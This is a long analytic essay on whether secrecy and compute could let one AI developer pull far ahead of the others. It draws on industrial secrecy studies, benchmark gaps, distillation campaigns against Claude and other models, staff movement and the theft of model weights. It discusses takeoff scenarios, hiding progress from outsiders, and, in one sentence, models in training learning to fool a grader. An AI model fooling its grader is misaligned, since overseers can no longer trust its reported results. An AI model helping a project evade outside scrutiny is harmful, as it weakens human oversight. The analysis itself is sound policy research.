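Managers think secrecy works fairly often. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) analysed a 1994 survey answered by 1,478 US industrial research laboratories. Managers estimated the share of their recent innovations for which secrecy and other methods had each effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage.

| Means of protection | New products | New processes |
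|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Being first (lead time) | 53% | 38% |
| Manufacturing ability | 46% | 43% |
| Sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

The columns add up to well over 100% because firms often protect one innovation in several ways. A chemical company may patent some parts of an invention and keep the rest secret.

The right-hand column, for processes, is probably more relevant to AI, because a way of training models is more like a manufacturing process than a product. A company can sell what a process makes without revealing the process. Secrecy scores the same in both columns, and it ranks first for processes only because the other methods score lower there.

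Secrecy had also become more popular. In a similar survey from 1983 (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987), secrecy ranked among the top two ways of protecting a new product in none of the 33 comparable industries. By 1994 it ranked in the top two in 24 of them. Cohen and colleagues didn't know why. Japanese managers who answered the same questions rated secrecy the least effective of the main methods, so its success may depend on business customs as well as on the technology.

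The survey doesn't show how long the secrets lasted. A manager who reports that secrecy "worked" may mean that it preserved a profitable lead for a year or two, which is compatible with Mansfield's finding that rivals learn the details within about a year. The survey also counts every innovation equally, though one secret may be worth more than all of a firm's other secrets.

### Knowledge that travels with people

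Some knowledge spreads slowly even after publication. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) tested this by looking at where patents are cited. Inventors in one city may cite each other simply because they work in the same industry, so the economists compared the citing patents with similar patents that didn't cite the original. The citing patents were more likely to come from the same place as the original, especially the same metropolitan area, and this difference faded very slowly.

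Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, applied the same method to American patents from 1976 to 2015 and found that the effect of distance had grown, both within the United States and between countries, so the internet does not seem to have removed it.

Anyone can read a patent from anywhere, but some of the useful knowledge probably travels through conversation and job changes. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) describes how engineers get know-how that their own firm lacks. It is often too specialised to appear in print, so they must either work it out themselves, which is slow and expensive, or ask someone who already knows, who frequently works for a competitor.

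Companies try to limit this with non-disclosure agreements and with non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to join a rival for some time after they leave. Non-competes are meant to protect the kind of know-how that made one product in seven so expensive to imitate, since a rival may find it cheaper to hire someone who has the know-how than to rediscover it. Cohen and colleagues mention these agreements as one form of secrecy, but had no data on whether firms were using them more.

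Proximity probably makes secrets leak much more to rival companies in the same city than to the rest of the world. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are both headquartered in San Francisco. Leaks between them could stop either from pulling away from the other while leaving both far ahead of everyone else. A takeoff would then be concentrated in a small group of companies rather than in a single project.

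### Who gets the benefits of research

Companies usually keep only part of the value of their own research. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated how much an American firm's research helps other firms by giving them ideas from how much it hurts them by taking their customers. To isolate cause and effect, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which lead firms to do more research for reasons unrelated to how promising it is. The gain from shared ideas was larger than the loss from lost customers, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that did the research.

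*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extends the data to 2015 and estimates that society's return on an additional dollar of research is four times the firm's, up from three times in the earlier period. Mansfield and colleagues had reached a similar result by studying 17 individual innovations, which had a median return of 56% a year for society and 25% for the innovator.

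A company that split the gains from trade equally with the rest of the world would stay below half of world output. If society gains four dollars for each dollar the innovator gains, three of those dollars go to everyone else. If all growth came from research and were divided this way, the company's share could approach only a quarter.

Some of the difference, however, goes to customers through cheaper or better products, even if no competitor learns anything. A project could therefore keep every secret and still enrich the rest of the world by selling to it.

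### Secret patents in the Second World War

The best evidence on the harms of secrecy comes from a case in which secrecy was compulsory. During World War II, the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications kept secret, about one in 25, including applications for radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Applicants could not get a patent or disclose the invention, though they could offer it to the government, and violations carried up to two years in prison. Almost all the remaining orders ended at the same time, in November 1945.

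Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified 6,353 patent applications that had been under these orders and later issued as patents. More important inventions were more likely to be made secret, so simply comparing these patents with others would mislead. Gross instead relied on the orders ending at the same time, which meant that an invention from 1940 had usually stayed secret for years and one from 1945 only for months. The sample leaves out the atomic bomb project, whose patents remained secret after the war.

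The secrecy orders seem to have worked, at least against people who relied on published sources. Gross traced 1,143 technical words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Words from secret patents jumped in frequency in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. This supports Yudkowsky's view that an organisation can keep secrets if it tries hard enough. But counting words in print can't detect espionage, and Soviet agents obtained detailed information about the atomic bomb during the same years.

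The inventors lost sales. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Firms that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without contracts from the government's wartime research office. Patent records can't fully distinguish firms that abandoned the research from those that only stopped patenting it. Gross thinks some did abandon research, because large firms would have reacted more strongly if firms had only been changing their legal tactics.

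Secrecy also held back later inventors. Among firms without research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for citations to ordinary patents of the same type and age. The missing citations were from inventions three or four years later, and the gap then faded, so other people's work seems to have missed one generation of follow-on inventions and then recovered.

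Two further results make hoarding look more attractive, despite its overall harm to later invention. Longer secrecy had no detectable effect on how often firms cited their own secret patents, so the harm fell on outsiders. Longer secrecy also did not reduce citations to patents held by government research contractors, who could ask permission to share secret work with trusted suppliers and others. A closed group may avoid much of the harm if it is large enough to include the people who would build on its discoveries.

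### When hoarding pays

A project gains from secrecy if it values the delay to its rivals more than the income and outside contributions it gives up. The wartime firms were unlikely to meet this condition because they lost their sales and were not trying to get ahead of anyone. A project attempting a local takeoff would value the delay much more. Slower research elsewhere might harm society, but the project would gain relative to everyone else.

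The value of outsiders' ideas is easy to underestimate. If a project's engineers never answer competitors' questions, competitors may stop answering theirs. Suppose a project produces 10 of every 100 new ideas in its field, and outsiders share the other 90 among themselves. If the project keeps its 10 secret and still learns all 90 of theirs, it can use 100 ideas and they can use 90. If outsiders retaliate and the project loses access to more than 10 of their 90 ideas (about 11%), it can use fewer ideas than they can. If half of the project's own ideas leak anyway, outsiders can use 95, so the project falls behind if it loses more than five of theirs.

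More generally, a project that produces a share *s* of all ideas, and leaks none, can lose access to up to *s*/(1 − *s*) of everyone else's ideas before it falls behind. That limit is 1% for a project that produces 1% of the ideas and 43% for one that produces 30%. A project that produces half of all ideas can cut itself off completely and still keep up with the rest. This calculation treats all ideas as equally valuable, which they aren't, but it explains why a developer might reasonably share its ideas while it is small and stop once it is larger.

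Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding the project's mistakes. When a laboratory publishes a method, others try it and discover where it fails. A closed project has to do all of this checking itself, and many copies of one AI model may overlook the same error. Recruitment is also harder, because researchers who can't publish have less to show their next employer, so some will want more money or go elsewhere.

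Customers supply both money and information, including the many small insights that Hanson thought Engelbart's team lacked. In Cohen and colleagues' survey, firms that relied on being first also tended to rely on their manufacturing, sales and service. Companies in ordinary industries therefore seem to defend a lead by selling quickly and widely, which a project can't do if it keeps its best work off the market.

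Developers rarely have to choose between complete secrecy and complete openness, though. A developer can sell access to a model while keeping its training methods secret, just as a chemical company can sell a product while hiding the process used to make it. The developer then keeps most of the income and loses mainly the criticism and exchange of ideas that come with publishing. Withholding the model entirely makes sense only if the product itself would reveal too much.

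### What changes when AI does the research

The older studies cover people who changed jobs and talked at a human pace, and products that took years to develop. Kokotajlo suggested that secrets might take just as long to leak even if AI shortened development time. In that case, a follower could fall much further behind.

In the earlier example, a product took three years to develop and its details took another year to leak. The copier finished 37 months behind, or about one product generation. Suppose AI makes both inventing and copying twelve times faster, so that a generation takes three months and copying it takes a little over two. If the details still take a year to leak, a follower that relies on copying will be 14 months behind. That lead is less than half as long as before, but it spans nearly five generations. If each generation is twice as good as the last, the leader's systems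 will be about 26 times as good as the follower's, instead of twice as good. This is well above the ninefold advantage that a project with a tenth of the world's research inputs needs.

If leaks also became twelve times faster, the follower would again be one generation behind. So the comparison depends almost entirely on whether leaks take a fixed amount of time or a fixed number of product generations. Mansfield's average doesn't show which, because it combines fast-moving and slow-moving industries.

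Kokotajlo expected spying to get harder once AI did the research, and ordinary leaks might become rarer too. AIs doing research don't resign, join a competitor or talk to former colleagues at conferences, and the project could inspect every message they sent. An AI project might also need to trust only a few dozen people, whereas the wartime secrecy orders relied on criminal penalties to keep thousands of inventors from disclosing their work.

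But a single leak of an AI model could be far worse than a leak of a factory's plans. A spy who photographs the plans still has to build the factory, and will lack the know-how of the people who run it. An AI model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, are a file, and whoever copies it gets the finished system and any research skill it contains, without repeating the work that produced it. The copy would also include the kind of know-how that protected one product in seven. The cost of imitation would then fall from 65% of the original cost to almost nothing, apart from the chips needed to run the copy.

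Secrets can also leak through a model's outputs, since a competitor can become a customer and train its own system on the answers. Keeping the model off the market would stop this, but the project would lose the revenue from selling it. It also wouldn't protect the weights, which the project would still have to store on every machine that runs its AI researchers.

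## Measured gaps between AI developers

If AI methods leaked as fast as the industrial secrets in Mansfield's surveys, followers would trail the leader by months rather than years. Since 2023, the measured gaps have mostly been that size. The leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other. The best Chinese models are about half a year behind them, and so are the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

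### Turning test scores into months

One test covers too little to rank AI models in general, so analysts combine many. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) averages nine tests into an index with a maximum of 100. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the index.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies less on hand-picked weights. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, it treats a test score as the result of a model's capability *C* and the test's difficulty *D*. In its simplest form,

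expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the answers right. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, choosing the ones that best predict every known score. On the resulting scale, which has no maximum, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150.

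The evaluator METR uses a more tangible unit called the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Time horizons for software tasks double about every four months, scaling01 estimates. A developer seven months behind the leader could therefore manage tasks less than a third as long.

It is hard to convert a difference in scores into months because developers release models at intervals. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When Kimi K2.6 came out, GPT-5 was more than eight months old and Gemini 3 Pro was five months old, so either number could be used as the gap.

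Most published figures also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Measuring the lead in time requires forecasting when the follower will reach the leader's present level. For Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, released in July, scaling01 calculated a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. But if Moonshot's trend continued, it would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview only in late December, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's launch. Published gaps therefore probably understate the lead in time, though a forecast from a fitted trend is much less certain than a record of past scores.

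The choice of tests matters as much. Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which at the time gave 58% of its weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents. But on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, it scored below an OpenAI model from seven months earlier.

Followers can also tune their models to tests whose questions are public. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis changed its index so that 60% of the weight came from tests with private questions or withheld answers. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Tuning may not explain all of the increase, because the firm also added harder tests. Google, which wasn't an obvious follower, lost ground too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's new model had tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, but on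 the revised index it was 7 points behind.

### The leading American companies

The gap between a leader and its nearest rival matters most for local takeoff, since a project can't outpace everyone else combined while another company keeps up with it.

OpenAI led Epoch AI's index for nearly a year after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it very narrowly at the end of February 2024. OpenAI retook first place in April and lost it to Anthropic again in June. No American company seems to have had as long a lead since. At the end of April 2026, the best public models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other, which is three to four months of progress at OpenAI's rate of about 14 points a year.

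Leads on the Artificial Analysis index have been short-lived too. In January 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within two points of each other, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. In June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was nearly five points ahead of any other company's model, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). About a month later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored within a point of it. On 1 September Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic five points ahead again, with Fable 5.1. OpenAI drew level the same month with GPT-6 Astra, although a change of tests may have helped.

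The turnover was even faster in the autumn. On 27 October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, but the next day Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic retook first place with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. By 18 November Google had a model slightly better than Carbon, Gemini 4 Neon, but it ranked third behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The winner also depended on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own set of professional tasks but found it bad at software engineering.

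A one-point change in the lead is weak evidence by itself, because a company tends to look best just after a release. How quickly OpenAI twice closed a five-point gap is more informative. If better AI were already giving the leader a compounding advantage over its nearest rival, Anthropic's leads should have lasted longer or grown.

### American and Chinese developers

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

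Other figures make the gap between US and Chinese models look almost closed. *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), The Next Web's summary of Stanford University's index, puts it at 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 and 2.7% in March 2026. The earlier figure is in percentage points and the later one is a percentage, so the true fall may be smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence of 10% to 15% over the previous year and 6% in June 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives a figure of about 3%.

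The gap between two developers' test scores can shrink even if the follower stays just as many months behind, because both scores eventually approach the test's maximum. Closing a small gap near the maximum can also take a lot of compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate by increasing training compute alone takes roughly 90 times as much compute. Two models that score 96% and 98% could therefore differ by that much in training compute.

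Estimates in months have changed much less. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from 2026, matched GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI concluded that the gap was widening, but The Decoder pointed out that the centre probably has a political agenda and that an independent index showed the gap staying roughly constant. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, was persuaded by Kimi K3's results in July that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But in November the writer Dan Wang still put the American lead at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. The same month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese developers could fall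 up to nine months behind, partly because of American limits on chips.

A gap of half a year or a little more is a reasonable summary for the whole period. It has sometimes been much wider or narrower, but the estimates in months don't show it steadily closing or growing.

### Closed and open-weight models

Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI measures the lag for each day by taking the best open-weight model available and counting back to the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. A closed model counts as significantly better if it beats the open one in more than 95% of simulations that allow for errors in the scores.

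This rule understates the gap, because a model can count as having caught up while its score is still lower. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the estimated gap rose from four months to six. The average difference in 2026 was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace, so six months may be the better estimate. A six-month open-weight gap would also be close to the Chinese one, as expected given that many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

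Evidence on whether the gap in hacking ability is narrowing is mixed. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute as finding that recent open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. An Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, listed in *Open-weight models*, put the gap at six to seven months, which is within the institute's recent range but does not show that the gap has kept closing.

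Downloadable models six months behind the frontier set a minimum for the AI capability available to the rest of the world. Anyone with enough chips can use one for research, even if every leading company stops selling access. But that minimum would stop rising if developers chose to stop releasing new models.

### Models that outsiders can't use

Public rankings leave out models that companies use but don't sell. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic released the model to a limited group of partners on 7 April, and in June it released Fable 5, the first model of that class available to the public. So the company may have had this level of AI about fifteen weeks before the public did.

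In late February, the best public model on Epoch AI's index was Gemini 3.1 Pro, at just under 157 points. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview at 161, with a likely range of 158 to 166. If the version Anthropic's employees had then was as good as the one it later launched, Anthropic was about four points ahead of the best public model, or half the average lead of closed models over open-weight ones. The employees' version may have been weaker, however, and nobody outside OpenAI or Google knows what unreleased models those companies had in February.

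Anthropic's lead over Moonshot is longer when counted from internal use. The forecast date for matching Mythos Preview is 8.6 months after its launch but ten months after Anthropic's staff got access. But Moonshot presumably also uses its models before releasing them, so only the difference between the two companies' delays should be added to the lead counted from launch. scaling01 thought more thorough safety testing in America might account for an extra month.

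Restricted releases became common in 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first in June, when nobody could use it, and Google initially gave only selected users access to Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon. A company can therefore top a public ranking with a model that most of its rivals can't try, let alone copy.

A developer can look weaker than it is if it hasn't released its best work. Before Argon, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a large new model, and its best public model was 12 points below GPT-6 Astra. The Argon announcement closed that gap. Google's researchers can't have made all that progress in a day, so much of the apparent gap must have reflected what Google had chosen to release.

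Still, there is little evidence of a decisive secret lead. Lambert (2026) interviewed Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. Denain doubted that people at OpenAI or Anthropic were seeing anything that would justify far more alarm than the public evidence does. He accepted that they might have early signs that outsiders lack, such as a sudden improvement in capability per unit of compute.

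### Shares of the world's compute

A project also needs less of a technological advantage if it has more of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used in December 2025. The table compares these estimates with a world total of 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents. Its last column shows the result of the research test for each share.

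| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of world AI compute | Productivity advantage needed to match everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11–15% | 6–8 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10–13% | 7–9 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7–10% | 9–12 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6–8% | 11–15 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4–5% | 19–25 times |

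The ranking is uncertain. Google DeepMind could have had from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. Even the top of that range is about a fifth of the smaller world total.

Chip owners have larger shares of AI compute than chip users. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Roughly half of Google's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's own models for business customers. If Google gave all its AI compute to DeepMind, DeepMind would need only a threefold advantage over the rest of the world, but Google would lose its cloud customers and have no chips left to run its search and advertising systems. The five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose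 from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

No developer is close to having most of the world's compute. If a developer with 10% to 15% of it kept growing a third faster than the world total, as OpenAI recently did, it would take four to six years to reach half. Epoch AI notes that by then the leading developers could no longer grow just by taking a larger share, and would depend on how many new chips the industry could make.

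OpenAI and Anthropic are also competing for the same chips. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic, the smaller of the two, is therefore catching up, which makes most of the compute more likely to end up with a few companies than with one.

### If AI did nearly all the research

At the current pace, a six-month lead does little to help a project pass the research test. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assumed, it multiplies the project's research by about 1.7. OpenAI would need a factor of six to eight to pass. Its closest rivals, which have much of the remaining compute, are often less than six months behind.

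These gaps come from a period when people still did much of the research and companies sold most of their best models. The leading companies also had about equally good AI, so none could use better AI to do research much faster than the others. If one company automated research first and kept the system to itself, its research could speed up while its rivals' did not. Rivals would also be unable to train their own models on the system's outputs, a method called distillation.

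Compute would also matter more if AI systems did the research. A Chinese laboratory can partly make up for having fewer chips with talented researchers, but the number of AI systems it could run would depend on its chips. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If this made Chinese developers' own research a seventh as fast as the American leader's, and copying continued to close 10% of the gap each month, the lead in time would settle at 8.6 months in the constant-speed version of Gan's model. If copying closed only 5% a month, it would settle at 17 months.

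Outsiders might not notice such a change for some time. Fifteen weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the public release of a similar model. If progress were ten times as fast, the same delay would hide nearly three years of progress at today's pace.

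## Cases of AI knowledge passing between developers

Followers have stayed within months of the leaders by learning from them in several ways at once. They watch what a rival's product can do, train on the product's answers, hire the rival's staff and read its papers, and occasionally someone steals its secrets. A project that wanted to pull away would have to block each of these separately, and blocking some would set it back much more than blocking others.

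### Showing that something works

When a company announces a new AI ability, its rivals learn that the ability is possible and get a rough idea of how to achieve it. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) identified the method as large-scale reinforcement learning applied to the model's chain of thought, or written-out reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other developers to train models on it.

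Hiding the reasoning didn't keep rivals away for long. In January 2025, four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also published its method, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The training uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and each answer gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

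score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 answers to a problem are right. The right answers then score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. DeepSeek trained an experimental version called R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds of 32 problems each, or about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

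DeepSeek gave its settings in detail and explained that it didn't use a second neural network to grade the reasoning because a model in training tends to find ways to fool such a grader. It also released R1's weights. Four months after OpenAI's announcement, any developer could read a working method for building this kind of model.

R1 is still a poor measure of how much OpenAI's demonstration helped. DeepSeek was already working on something similar before o1 appeared, having published the scoring rule in early 2024. OpenAI had also been developing o1 before announcing it, so its real lead was longer than four months. The US government also alleges that DeepSeek had another kind of help.

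### Training on a rival's answers

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can extract more than answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek asked Anthropic's model Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and used it as a grader whose scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

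In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with it. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

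China's Commerce Ministry called the charges groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. DeepSeek's researchers gave a narrower answer in 2025, when they told reviewers for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning generated by OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train the underlying model may have contained some AI-written text.

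Anthropic describes fairly specific evidence, including shared payment methods and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it hasn't published the underlying records, and it uses the allegations to argue for chip export controls it already supported. The agencies' document gives even less evidence, and one of its claims can't be true of the original R1. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and an earlier model, V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have used it only for later versions.

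Judging by the number of exchanges, distillation from Claude probably explains more of some companies' progress than others'. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than 1% of Anthropic's total, and about 3% of the number of answers R1-Zero wrote for itself in training. They could still have helped, because a few thousand good examples can be enough to start a model off well. DeepSeek may also have taken far more from other companies. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are much more likely to have made a significant difference.

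Distillation can be very fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. If so, some of what Anthropic released in June 2026 was in a competitor's product by the end of July. OpenAI's president said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

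To defend against distillation, Anthropic has built software to detect suspicious patterns of questions, tightened identity checks for the kinds of account distillers most often abuse, and begun sharing warning signs with other laboratories. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

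These measures seem to have had some effect by November. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Moonshot's work. Z.ai missed a November target for its next large model, and one person partly blamed the safeguards. New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect the same month and could delay both companies further, so the two causes will be hard to separate.

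Moonshot responded to the safeguards by turning to Google's and Meta's models. As long as several companies sell models of about the same quality, one company's defences mostly lead distillers to switch to another's models. Defences would work better for a project with a long lead, because the other models available to distill would be much worse than its own. Distillation therefore helps developers keep up in a close race more than it helps those far behind catch up.

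If the leader sells only a system six months older than the one its researchers use, a follower that copies it will still be about six months behind. Distillation also copies what a model does without revealing how its developer trained it, so a follower may gain the skill and still have to discover the next training method itself.

### Staff who change employers

Former OpenAI employees, including people who had led the work on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. They brought direct experience of building the best language model in the world at the time, so the knowledge reached a new developer without a security breach. Three years later, Anthropic briefly had the top-scoring model on Epoch AI's index.

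John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the work on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible. He moved to Anthropic in August 2024, left about six months later, and is now chief scientist of a third company, Thinking Machines, according to *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Two other Thinking Machines founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

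Competition for such people became extremely expensive in 2025, when Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. By April 2026, Meta's best public model was within a few months of its rivals'. The new staff probably helped a lot, but Meta also had an enormous amount of compute, so its recovery can't be attributed to their knowledge alone.

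Employers have few ways to stop this. California law voids nearly all non-compete agreements, so employers in the state, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, have to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade secret lawsuits. Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025 for allegedly taking confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI, and sued OpenAI itself a month later. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the case against OpenAI. The judge found that even if former xAI employees had taken secrets, xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to do so or that they used the secrets at OpenAI.

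The law only prohibits researchers from taking files and specific secrets to a new employer. A researcher who remembers that an expensive experiment failed can save the new employer from repeating it, and a court is unlikely to find out.

### Published methods and stolen files

Publication has probably spread more AI knowledge than any other route. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. DeepSeek released R1 along with smaller models, which it had made by training Meta's and Alibaba's open-weight models on R1's answers. Knowledge also flows from China to the United States, where nearly 200 American startups have urged the government not to cut off Chinese open models, according to Chen and Li. A leader that stopped sharing its work would still have to outpace what these developers can build from each other's releases.

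In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI computing systems while working with Chinese firms. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them online within about a week. Meta had shared those weights with many outsiders, so the leak is weak evidence that weights kept inside a company would leak.

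In a 2024 report for the research institute RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues assessed how well developers could protect such weights. They identified 38 ways an attacker might steal them and described five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that withstands the most capable governments. They thought that no developer could yet reach the top level, and that getting there would take years and help from national security agencies. Companies have since improved their defences, but Anthropic designed the stronger protection it introduced for its weights in 2025 mainly against criminals and corporate spies. It did not aim to stop state programmes that target the company specifically.

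A project might therefore protect its weights from ordinary competitors and still lose them to a government. One theft would give the thief the leader's current model, but the thief would start to fall behind again once the leader trained a better one. Only a thief with enough chips to do research with the stolen model could use it to stay close.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, OpenAI and two mathematicians disagreed about how one of them had reached a result. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him privately, had proved that the closely related Euler equations can break down this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They had not yet published the proof.

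On 1 September OpenAI researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous maths questions that include Navier–Stokes. They set a new internal model to work on all the problems that were still open. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that 88 hours later, a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down under a smooth force. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

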